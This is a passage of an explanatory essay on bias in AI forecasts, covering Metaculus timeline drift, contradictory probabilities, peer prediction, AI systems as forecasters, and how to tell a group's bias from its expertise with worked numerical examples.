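By that measure, Metaculus forecasts on AI moved about 50% too much, which is suggestive but could easily be wrong. Many of the AI questions respond to the same news, and the table doesn't give a margin of error. The set also included questions about quantities, for which *p*(1 − *p*) is the wrong measure of uncertainty.

Questions with more excess movement also had worse Brier scores, with a correlation of 0.26 overall and 0.36 on 33 AI questions. Overreaction could explain this, but so could surprising events, which move forecasts a lot and worsen the scores of earlier forecasts.

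Another check is whether forecasts have momentum. A rational forecaster's expected change today is zero even if their forecast rose yesterday, whereas slow updaters tend to keep moving the same way. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* measured this on about 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Most forecasts tended to reverse the next day, probably because a few people's answers made them jump around. Questions with the most forecasters had slight momentum over one day (a correlation of roughly 0.1) and none over two. So Metaculus doesn't seem slow from day to day, but this check can't detect a community that takes years to accept an idea.

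### Timelines that keep getting shorter

In April and May 2022, the date Metaculus forecasters predicted for general AI twice moved up by about five years. The second move followed DeepMind's release of Gato, a single system that could play games and handle language. Eliezer Yudkowsky mocked the forecasters, saying that a slightly better reasoner spends life watching others slowly update in directions the reasoner foresaw six years before. If people can tell which way their forecast will move, they should move it now, so a timeline that keeps shortening looks like a sign of bias.

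*Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (Jotto999, 2022) criticised Yudkowsky for implying superior foresight without a scored record to support it. In the comments, Daniel Kokotajlo partly took Yudkowsky's side, arguing that Gato only combined components that researchers had already published, so Metaculus should have updated earlier. A forecaster on the Metaculus question gave a more ordinary reason for not updating earlier. The question required one system to do both language tasks and games, and the forecaster had doubted that anyone would bother to build one soon. After Gato, the forecaster moved their estimate from 2034 to 2026. That update was reasonable given the question's criteria, and it needn't imply a change of mind about AI in general.

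In a longer reply to Yudkowsky, another forecaster challenges the principle itself. A rational forecast must equal the *average* of the forecasts that might replace it, but it doesn't have to be equally likely to rise and fall. If a likely small move one way is balanced by an unlikely large move the other way, the forecast will usually drift in a predictable direction.

If someone rolls a ten-sided die once a day for ten days, the chance of at least one zero is 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%. After each day without a zero, the chance falls, to 61%, 57%, 52% and so on down to 0%. Each morning until a zero comes up, a forecaster knows there is a 90% chance that their forecast will be lower by evening. Lowering it early would still be a mistake, because there is also a 10% chance that it will jump to 100%. On the first day, the expected forecast for that evening is 0.9 × 61.3% + 0.1 × 100% = 65%, the same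 as the starting forecast. A forecast of whether AI will cause a catastrophe by a given date behaves in much the same way for as long as nothing happens.

Changes in a forecast can be skewed even without a deadline. Someone who gives a candidate a 60% chance of winning an election should expect the next piece of news to probably be favourable. It might have a two-in-three chance of raising the forecast to 63% and a one-in-three chance of lowering it to 54%, which averages 60%. Anyone who thinks AGI by 2050 is likely should similarly expect that they will probably become more confident as time passes.

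Forecast dates can also drift. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that current methods will produce AGI in 2035, and a 20% chance that they will fail and AGI will take until 2095. The mean date is 2047. As evidence comes in, there is an 80% chance that this date will move 12 years earlier and a 20% chance that it will move 48 years later. Most such forecasters would see their timelines shorten steadily without having made any mistake. The Metaculus date is a median, which is even less constrained than a mean, since a rational person's median doesn't have to equal the average of their future medians.

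Combining forecasts can also cause drift. If 100 people forecast 80% and a different ten switch to 10% each day, the average falls by seven points a day for ten days, although each person changed their mind only once. Metaculus gives newer forecasts more weight, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

The Metaculus date has also moved in both directions. It was 2036 at one point in July 2022, 2043 in September 2022 and 2038 some time later. Someone who had predicted that it would move five years in each direction within three years would have been right.

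Steady drift can therefore be rational, but forecasters who update too slowly also produce it. A commenter guessed that slow updaters are about twice as likely as rational ones to produce a pattern like the one on Metaculus, but admitted making the number up. If we first thought the two explanations equally likely, that ratio would raise the chance of slow updating to two in three. The pattern does seem to be weak evidence of slow updating. Many resolved questions would provide stronger evidence. If events that forecasters give 80% happen 95% of the time, and the gap grows with each revision, the forecasters are updating too slowly.

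If the crowd moves toward your forecasts, that doesn't prove you are skilled. Suppose the crowd correctly gives ten events a 90% chance each, and an overconfident forecaster gives each 99%. If nine happen, the crowd moves toward the overconfident forecaster nine times out of ten, yet that forecaster's average Brier score is 0.098, worse than the crowd's 0.090. People with short timelines may well have been right before everyone else, but their memory of repeatedly being proved right isn't enough to show it.

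The same dispute arises over estimates of AI risk. *Somewhat against “just update all the way”* defends people whose estimates rise gradually against the complaint that they should notice the trend and adopt the estimate it is heading toward. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks people who consider AI doom unlikely should usually expect to grow less worried, so steadily growing worry is a warning sign. He makes an exception for a small risk that depends on a likely event. If someone thinks AGI has an 80% chance of arriving by 2050 and would then carry a 5% risk of doom, their total risk estimate is 4%. That estimate rises to 5% when AGI arrives and falls to zero only later, if all goes well.

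That exception covers a rise of one point. A rational forecaster whose estimate is 4% has at most a 13% chance (4/30) of ever raising it to 30%, whatever the reason. If someone's estimate has risen that far, either they received surprising evidence or 4% was too low to begin with.

### Probabilities that contradict one another

A forecaster's probabilities can contradict each other. An event can't be more probable than a broader event that includes it, and the chance that something happens by 2050 can't exceed the chance that it happens by 2100. Researchers can check forecasts against these coherence rules without knowing anything about AI.

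Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 5%, and the chance of extinction from AI that people can't control at 10%. ESPAI's two median answers had this pattern. At least one number is wrong, because the first event includes the second and can't be less likely. The forecaster can improve without knowing which number is wrong, since changing both to 7.5% lowers the sum of the two Brier scores in every case. The sum falls by about 0.001 if neither event happens or both do, and by about 0.05 if AI causes extinction while people can still control it.

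But 7.5% could still be far too high or far too low. The contradiction shows that there is an error, but not its direction. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance of AGI by 2050, a 20% chance that AGI would cause a catastrophe by then if it arrived, and a 2% chance of a catastrophe from AGI by 2050. The first two numbers imply 6%, not 2%. The forecaster could raise the last number to 6% and become more worried, lower the chance of AGI to 10% and have a longer timeline, or lower the risk from AGI if it arrives to about 7% and become less worried about AGI itself.

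Some contradictions in a group's forecast come from the way somebody combined the answers. Here are three people who each divide 100% sensibly among three periods for AGI:

| Forecaster | Before 2040 | 2040 to 2060 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| B | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| C | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| Median | 30% | 30% | 30% |

The medians add up to 90%, even though each forecaster's probabilities add up to 100%. Means would add up to 100%. The rule that a broader event must be at least as likely as a narrower one it includes is a safer test, because if everyone in a group follows it, their medians will too.

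Metaculus has produced many odd forecasts. One commenter noticed that the combined forecast on an AGI question gave a 4% chance that AGI already existed, and that forecasts could put 14% on answers that a question's own rules excluded. Another was puzzled that the forecasts put 11 years between "weak" general AI and the stronger kind, but only ten months between the stronger kind and superintelligence. Those forecasts could be consistent, since the questions had different criteria. The first commenter blamed most of the inconsistencies on a lack of effort, because nearly all the forecasters are unpaid and questions with prize money get more attention. If so, the inconsistencies are little evidence that hopes or loyalties biased the forecasts.

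Coherent forecasts aren't necessarily accurate. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025), 67 experts forecast the creation of "digital minds", meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median probabilities were 20% by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100, with 73% for digital minds ever being created and 90% for their being possible at all. These numbers rise as they should, but they would also do so if each were halved.

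### Predicting what other people will say

Organisers can also score forecasters on how well they predict one another's answers. In the simplest version, each person gives a probability and then guesses the median answer of some group. The score is the squared difference between the guess and the actual median, which the organisers know as soon as everyone has answered.

A stricter version tries to reward honest forecasts of the event itself. Two teams of skilled forecasters work without seeing each other's forecasts, and the organisers pay each team for matching the other's median. Each team's best strategy is usually to study the evidence and give the answer that another careful team would reach. This fails if the teams share a bias. If both predict that an AI system will pass some test in 2048 and the true date is 2040, they will still be paid in full.

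Karger and colleagues found that the XPT participants most convinced of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts, which suggests that they thought their own view was more common than it was. This doesn't show that their risk estimates were too high. The experts' median for extinction from AI was 3%. Suppose a worried participant believes the risk is 20% and guesses that the experts will say 12%, while a sceptic believes it is 0.4% and guesses 3%. The sceptic guessed the experts' median correctly, but the true risk could still be much closer to 20% than to 0.4%.

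Misjudging other people's views matters for anyone who defers to them. If the worried participant had reached 20% by giving half the weight to what they thought experts believed, wrongly putting the experts' figure at 12% would have added 4.5 points to their own forecast. They could correct that error from the survey results, before the outcome is known.

People whose views are near the group's median also have an unfair advantage in predicting it. If everyone assumes that the group agrees with them, the person at the median gets a perfect score without any insight. Good predictors would then tend to have moderate risk estimates for reasons unrelated to the risk. Organisers can reduce this problem by asking people to predict the views of several groups, such as superforecasters, safety researchers and the public, because few people are in the middle of all three.

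Caviola and Saad also asked their participants for peer forecasts about the timing of digital minds and how many members of the public would believe in them. They compared participants' accuracy on these with the same people's other forecasts. In a survey like theirs, this comparison can show who understands the field's opinions, but it can't correct for who is in the field. Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who consider digital minds likely or important.

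A different sample is a better check on that. In Dreksler and colleagues' survey of AI researchers, the median date for a 50% chance of AI with subjective experience was also 2050, and the median probability by 2100 was 70%, close to the 65% in Caviola and Saad's smaller survey. Caviola and Saad counted only digital minds with at least roughly a human's capacity for welfare, which ought to make their dates somewhat later, so the selection may have made some difference, but probably not a huge one.

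### AI systems as outside forecasters

AI systems now match top human forecasters on ordinary questions. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best are specialised systems from forecasting start-ups, with general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind. The Forecasting Research Institute reached a similar conclusion about parity in July 2026, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. In a Metaculus contest in spring 2026, ten professionals beat the ten best bots by 1.25 points per question, down from 20 points a year earlier and small enough to be due to chance.

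An AI system has no career in safety research and no friends who might be disappointed by its forecast, so it could be a useful outsider. Researchers can also easily put a hundred wordings of a question to fresh copies of the same system and measure how much the answer changes, whereas a survey can give each person only one wording.

An AI system isn't much of an outsider in other ways. These systems learned from human writing, including the forecasts we would like them to check, and different models tend to make the same errors. The companies that train them also have a stake in what the systems tell people about AI. A system's answer on p(doom) may reflect what its developers considered suitable for it to say.

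Some of their success may also depend on human forecasts. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that the leading systems could be copying market prices, citing a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the market's. Good Judgment sells the work of superforecasters, so it has a reason to find fault with AI systems. But another analysis of ForecastBench found that 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than the market price they had seen, and that none demonstrably beat it. Market prices would give a system that relies on them little help in forecasting human extinction, because nobody could collect on a winning bet that it would happen.

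Most disputes about AI policy depend on conditional forecasts, such as how likely a catastrophe is if governments impose strict rules. About a year before Alexander's article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters. A new test should give a better measure within a few months.

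Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose AI is dangerous in 20% of possible futures and fairly safe in the rest, and that strict rules would halve the risk in both. Governments are more likely to impose rules if they see danger:

| Kind of future | Chance | Chance of strict rules | Risk with rules | Risk without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 20% | 80% | 15% | 30% |
| Fairly safe | 80% | 10% | 0.5% | 1% |
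| Both combined | 100% | 24% | 10.2% | 2.5% |

An accurate forecaster would put the risk at 10.2% if governments impose strict rules and 2.5% if they don't. Someone who took this as advice would oppose the rules, even though they halve the risk.

Getting the causal answer means separating the two kinds of future, and real questions have many variables. Ten yes-or-no variables make 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a human panel but manageable for an AI system. At least one company already tries something like this, but no study has shown how well it works. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing causal forecasts in Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on. That will show whether AI systems can tell cause from coincidence in a game, though doing so in politics may be harder.

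Outside forecasts are also weak on AI progress. In summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and it did so in September. One miss at 5% proves little, but Alexander writes that both kinds of forecaster have underestimated AI progress every year. The forecasters therefore err in the same direction as the people they are supposed to check. Not every expert Alexander consulted agreed that there was a problem.

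Nobody knows how well these systems forecast decades ahead. The 297 questions in the Metaculus contest all resolved within months. Researchers can't test this by asking a 2026 model to forecast 2015 as if it were 1990, because its training data includes what happened. They could train a model only on text from before 1990, but there may not be enough of it to produce a capable forecaster.

Researchers could give AI systems the same tests as people. They could ask a system for thousands of related probabilities and look for contradictions, or give it the news day by day and measure its belief movement. Algorithms can fail the movement test too. Augenblick and Rabin found that a well-known algorithm for predicting baseball games moved 7% less than its uncertainty fell. Coherence would be weak evidence of good judgement, however, because developers could train a system to make its answers agree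 with one another without making any of them more accurate.

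## Telling bias from expertise

A group whose forecasts differ from everyone else's may be biased, or its members may know something others don't. AGI researchers, for example, expected human-level AI about two decades sooner than other AI researchers. AI Impacts suspected selection bias but acknowledged that expertise was hard to rule out. If expertise explains the gap, correcting for bias would discard what these researchers know.

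### Four explanations for one gap

At least four things could lead specialists to give earlier dates than outsiders:

| Explanation | Why specialists' dates would be earlier | Observation that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | People who already expected AGI soon became specialists | Newcomers give early dates on their first day and hardly change them afterwards |
| Knowledge | Specialists have seen results that outsiders haven't | Outsiders give earlier dates once they see the same results |
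| Incentive | Early dates bring specialists money, status or a sense of purpose | Specialists give later dates once they stop benefiting from early ones, although they still see the same results |
| Different definitions | Specialists have an easier milestone in mind | The gap shrinks when everyone forecasts the same precisely described test |

Definitions are the easiest to check, because a survey only has to describe the milestone precisely. Incentives are probably the hardest, because people who leave an AI company usually lose access to its results along with their salary. If they then forecast a later date, either loss could be the reason.

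A gap between specialists' and outsiders' forecasts can have several causes at once. Suppose the gap is 20 years but falls to 15 when everyone forecasts the same test, and newcomers to the specialty already give dates six years earlier than outsiders do. Different definitions then account for five years of the gap. Another six years existed when people joined, and nine developed later, through knowledge, incentives or deference to colleagues. Even the six years needn't be bias, because some people may have joined after understanding the evidence sooner than others did.

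The outsiders could also be the biased group. They may be people who never took AGI seriously enough to study it, or who would be embarrassed if it arrived soon.

### Bias, information and noise

Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, developed a way to measure a group's lean separately from its knowledge, as long as many of its forecasts have resolved. They distinguish three components:

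- Bias is a consistent tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low.
- Information is the part of the variation in forecasts that follows what actually happens.
- Noise is the part that has nothing to do with what happens.

Suppose a researcher tosses a fair coin twice and asks for the probability of two heads, which is 25%. A forecaster who sees only the first toss will say 0% after tails and 50% after heads. These forecasts average 25%, so they are unbiased, and they vary only because the forecaster has information about the first toss. Another forecaster who sees the first toss but wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time will say 0% or 60%. Those forecasts average 30%, so this forecaster is biased.

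A third forecaster sees the first toss and an unrelated one, and mistakes the unrelated toss for the second. This person says 100% if both of the tosses they saw are heads and 0% otherwise. The average forecast is still 25%, but the variance is 0.1875, of which 0.0625 is information and 0.125 is noise.

For real events, Satopää and colleagues imagine adding up everything that bears on the outcome into one number, *Z\**, which follows a bell curve with a variance of 1. The event happens if *Z\** is positive. A forecaster's reading of the evidence is another number, *Z*, and the components are

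bias = mean(*Z*) − mean(*Z\**)

information = Cov(*Z*, *Z\**)

noise = Var(*Z*) − Cov(*Z*, *Z\**).

The covariance, Cov, measures how much the two numbers rise and fall together. Information ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 would allow perfect foresight. The forecaster then states a probability of Φ(*Z*/√(1 − information)), where Φ converts the number in parentheses into a probability. For example, Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(−0.84) is 20%.

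Nobody can observe *Z* or *Z\** directly, so researchers estimate the components from resolved questions:

1. They phrase every question in the same direction, so that "yes" always means a change from the status quo.
2. They count how often "yes" was right, which gives the mean of *Z\**.
3. They compare the forecasts with the outcomes. Forecasts that are too high overall point to bias. Higher forecasts for events that happened than for events that didn't point to information, and the remaining scatter to noise.
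4. A computer finds which values of the three components fit all the forecasts and outcomes best, and how uncertain those values are.

Satopää and colleagues applied this to the 2011–2015 geopolitical tournament that first identified superforecasters. These are their estimates for 140 questions, using forecasts made 30 days before each question resolved:

| | Untrained individuals | Superforecasters |
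|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0.36 | −0.09 |
| Information | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Noise | 1.02 | 0.28 |
| Brier score | 0.19 | 0.08 |

Lower noise accounts for about half of the superforecasters' advantage, lower bias for a third and better information for a sixth. They seem to succeed more by being consistent than by reading the news unusually cleverly. The probability that they were less biased is only 90%, whereas they were almost certainly less noisy and better informed.

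In about the last ten days before questions resolved, superforecasters were more biased than ordinary teams because they gave too little chance of change. Satopää and colleagues suspect that some were trying to win. A forecaster who thinks an event has a 5% chance but reports 0.5% will get a slightly better score 95% of the time and a much worse score the other 5%.

Noise can look like bias because random errors push the average forecast of an unlikely event toward 50%. About 20% of the events in this comparison happened, but the estimates in the table imply that the untrained group's average forecast was about 37%. Removing only the group's bias would lower that average to 28%, which is still too high because of the random errors. So a group whose average estimate of a rare disaster is too high may be inconsistent without being alarmist. Medians, which most AI surveys report, largely avoid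 this problem.

Simple averaging does little to reduce bias. In a later paper, *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, the same team found that it improves forecasts almost entirely by reducing noise, while prediction markets and some statistical methods also reduce bias.

A group can also be biased and well informed at the same time. Suppose specialists and outsiders forecast whether AI will pass each of 200 tests, and it passes 80 of them, or 40%:

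| | Average forecast for tests AI passed | Average forecast for tests AI failed | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 71% | 36% | 50% |
| Outsiders | 33% | 28% | 30% |

On average, the specialists' forecasts are ten points too high and the outsiders' are ten points too low. But the specialists gave the tests AI passed an average probability 35 points higher than the tests it failed, while the outsiders' gap was only five points. Lowering every specialist forecast by ten points would remove their bias and keep the 35-point gap that reflects their expertise. Averaging the two groups' forecasts would also remove the bias, but would shrink the gap to 20 points.

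This method doesn't work on forecasts that never resolve, because measuring bias and information requires comparing forecasts with outcomes. One resolved event isn't enough either. Satopää and colleagues point out that we will never know whether Nate Silver's 70% forecast of a Hillary Clinton victory in 2016 was off because of bias or noise. If fifty specialists all expect AGI in 2032, they may share information or a misconception, and their forecasts would look the same either way.

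Resolved questions about AI are also hard to use, because the model treats questions as independent. In the tournament, forecasts of different events had an average correlation of only 0.12, since the subjects ranged from bond yields to Arctic sea ice. AI benchmarks are much more closely related, so 140 questions about them would provide far less evidence. Satopää and colleagues also excluded questions open for more than 180 days, and a group's bias may be different over fifty years than over six months.

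### Believing something because of one's circle

When there are no outcomes to check a forecast against, critics often make a debunking argument, which challenges a belief by pointing to where it came from. They might tell a forecaster, "You only expect AGI soon because everyone you work with does." Having such colleagues isn't evidence about AI, so the critics conclude that the forecaster should be less confident. A common reply is that this argument commits the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a belief by its origin instead of the reasons for it.

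The philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He later noticed that philosophers who had studied at Oxford tended to accept a distinction between statements true by definition and statements true because of how the world is. Those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments.

In *Irrelevant Influences*, Vavova (2016) asks when people should worry on discovering that something irrelevant, such as where they studied, influenced their beliefs. Vavova argues that people with good reasons for a belief can't always dismiss the worry by counting themselves lucky to have gone to the right university. In an imaginary experiment, you read some data and conclude that pet therapy helps elderly patients. The experimenters then reveal that they used hidden images to make half of the participants misread the data, but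 won't say which half. You can't argue that you must be in the unaffected half because pet therapy works, since whether it works is now in doubt.

Vavova's rule is that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good reason to think they are mistaken. That reason must be independent of the belief itself and of the arguments for it. Cohen thought the two universities were equally good, so the disagreement between their graduates was a reason for doubt. It would have been a weaker reason if he had known, say, that Harvard's professors were unusually charismatic and their students more easily swayed.

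Suppose a graduate gets offers from a safety institute and a university department, thinks them equally good, and tosses a coin. Five years later, the institute's staff expect AGI in 2032 and the department's expect it in 2060, though both have read the same papers. The debunking argument holds here and applies to both groups. It fails if the institute's staff have spent those years testing unreleased models that the department has never seen, because their circle then influenced their forecast by giving them evidence.

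Roger White gives a simpler example of a harmless influence. He knows that David Hume was born in 1711 only because he studied philosophy, but studying philosophy is a good way to find out. Worsnip, in *Suspiciously Convenient Beliefs and the Pathologies of (Epistemological) Ideal Theory*, agrees that this belief is safe, because nothing about how White acquired it suggests irrational thinking. But a billionaire's belief that income tax is theft is so convenient that motivated reasoning becomes a likely explanation, even if the billionaire is sincere and has sophisticated arguments.

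Several convenient conclusions are stronger evidence of bias than one. Suppose motivated reasoning always leads to the convenient conclusion and fair reasoning does so half the time. If we start with a 50% chance that someone's reasoning is motivated, one convenient conclusion raises it to 67%, and five unrelated ones raise it to 97%. But a forecaster's conclusions about AI are usually related, since several can follow from one honest belief about AI's goals.

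The genetic fallacy objection is correct when a critic concludes that a belief is false because someone got it from their friends. It is also strong when other people can check the reasons for the belief directly. The bug in the *AI 2027* model, for example, was a mistake regardless of who wrote the code or why.

The objection is much weaker when a forecast rests on personal judgement. Worsnip notes that motivated reasoning often means giving some evidence slightly too much weight, which is hard for critics to demonstrate and for the reasoner to notice. AI Impacts similarly limits its argument about selection to predictions based on judgement rather than on explicit procedures that others can verify. Many estimates of p(doom) are based on judgement, so their origin matters more.

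Joshi argues in *Debunking Creedal Beliefs* that beliefs are especially suspect when being wrong would do the believer almost no harm and other people are watching what they believe. These conditions fit a forum member's view of the year 2100 better than an investor's forecast of next year's revenue.

### Suspicion of opponents

People suspect their opponents of bias much more readily than they suspect themselves. *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* (Ballantyne, 2015) describes a tempting line of reasoning: "I'm right, so they're wrong. They are clever and well informed, so they must be biased." Someone who expects AGI in 2030 and someone who expects it in 2130 could use this same argument against each other.

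A better argument identifies something known to distort judgement, shows that it applies to the person, and checks for anything that might counteract it. One of Ballantyne's examples is a father who thinks his son gave the best performance at a school music contest. We would normally discount this opinion, but less so if the father judges such contests professionally and has trained himself not to favour his own students. Similarly, if a forecaster owns shares in an AI company, a long record of accurate forecasts about that company might be a reason to discount their opinion less.

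Psychologists have found that people judge whether others are biased by their behaviour, but judge their own bias by introspection. Introspection usually doesn't reveal bias, and people tend to remember their efforts to be fair. In some experiments, participants read detailed accounts of what other people had been thinking, believed the accounts, and still considered those people more biased than themselves.

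Ballantyne compares this to a pilot at high altitude, where lack of oxygen impairs reasoning without the pilot feeling any different. The pilot needs an oxygen detector because people can feel clear-headed even when they are short of oxygen. A forecaster likewise needs some outside check, such as a scored record of past forecasts.

One safeguard is to write down a rule for discounting forecasts before deciding whom to apply it to. Someone who discounts forecasts from people whose income depends on the answer should discount those of company executives, grant-funded safety researchers and writers of sceptical books. Discounting all of them may do little to settle the dispute. *Debunking the Climate Sceptic and the Threat of Self‐Defeat* (2026) raises a similar problem about climate change. If political values shape ordinary people's factual beliefs, those who accept the science may have to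 ask whether values shaped their belief too.

Some philosophers also think it can be wrong to explain away another person's views. Flowerree argues in *When to Psychologize?* that we should dismiss someone's sincere reasons in this way only if we are in a position to know that they are in bad faith. Worsnip (2026), in *In Defense of Psychologizing*, disagrees. Flowerree's standard would rule out much reasonable doubt about forecasts, because biased forecasters are often sincere. It is a weaker objection to comparing whole groups while still answering their arguments.

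### Correcting a suspected lean

Someone who suspects that a forecast is biased can become less confident in it, shift it or look for independent evidence.

Becoming less confident makes sense when the direction of the bias is unknown. Suppose a forecaster expects AGI in 2040 with a standard deviation of eight years, then realises that their circle may have biased the estimate in either direction, with a standard deviation of six years. The combined standard deviation is √(8² + 6²) = 10 years, and the forecast stays centred on 2040.

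Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 1% and comes to doubt their circle's judgment should become less confident by moving toward the estimate they would have reached without its influence, rather than toward 50%. That estimate could be 3% or 0.3%.

Shifting the forecast requires knowing both the direction and the size of the bias. As Vavova points out, people generally can't correct for an influence without knowing how it affected them. Suppose specialists forecast 2035, and a reader who suspects hype adds ten years:

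| True date | Error of the specialists' forecast | Error after adding ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 5 years late | 15 years late |
| 2035 | None | 10 years late |
| 2039 | 4 years early | 6 years late |
| 2045 | 10 years early | None |
| 2055 | 20 years early | 10 years early |

Adding ten years to the specialists' forecast helps only if the forecast is more than five years early, which is half the size of the correction. If the reader thinks there is a 50% chance that the specialists are ten years early and a 50% chance that they aren't biased at all, adding five years minimizes the expected squared error due to bias. That error is then 25, compared with 50 for adding either ten years or nothing.

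Adjusting specialists' forecasts to remove the whole gap with another group is usually too much, because it assumes that the specialists know nothing extra. For example, adding two decades to the AGI researchers' median of 2033 would give 2053, slightly later than the 2051 that other AI researchers gave.

A correction can also make a group's existing error worse. The XPT experts underestimated the chances of the four AI results that came about. Halving their probabilities to remove hype would have worsened their average Brier score on those results from 0.58 to 0.77.

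Forecasters may have already corrected for their own bias. Suppose a safety researcher's first impression is a 20% risk, but the researcher reports 10% to allow for the influence of worried colleagues. A journalist halves this to 5% for the same reason, and an official who reads the article halves it again to 2.5%. If 10% was right, the official's estimate is a quarter of what it should be.

Satopää and colleagues show that their model can't detect whether forecasters have corrected their own biases, even with resolved questions, because a forecaster who has fully corrected a bias produces the same forecasts as one who never had it. The simplest remedy is to ask forecasters which biases they have already corrected for.

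Independent evidence removes some of the guesswork in telling bias from expertise. Yarandi's *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors* describes "gray cases", in which learning about an influence on a belief is worrying and gives the person a reason to investigate, but doesn't justify giving up the belief. Most suspicions about AI forecasts are probably gray cases.

An experiment could measure how much of the gap between specialists' and outsiders' forecasts comes from knowledge. Researchers would recruit outsiders with no stake in AI and show a random half of them the specialists' evidence, including results that point to slow progress, but not the specialists' forecasts. Suppose the specialists expect an AI milestone in 2035, the uninformed outsiders expect it in 2055 and the informed ones in 2041. The evidence then accounts for 14 of the 20 years. The other six could come from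 bias, or from practical experience that specialists can't put into a document.

If the informed outsiders still said 2054, knowledge would be a much less convincing explanation. AI companies hold a lot of the relevant evidence, so they would have to give the outsiders confidential access to it.
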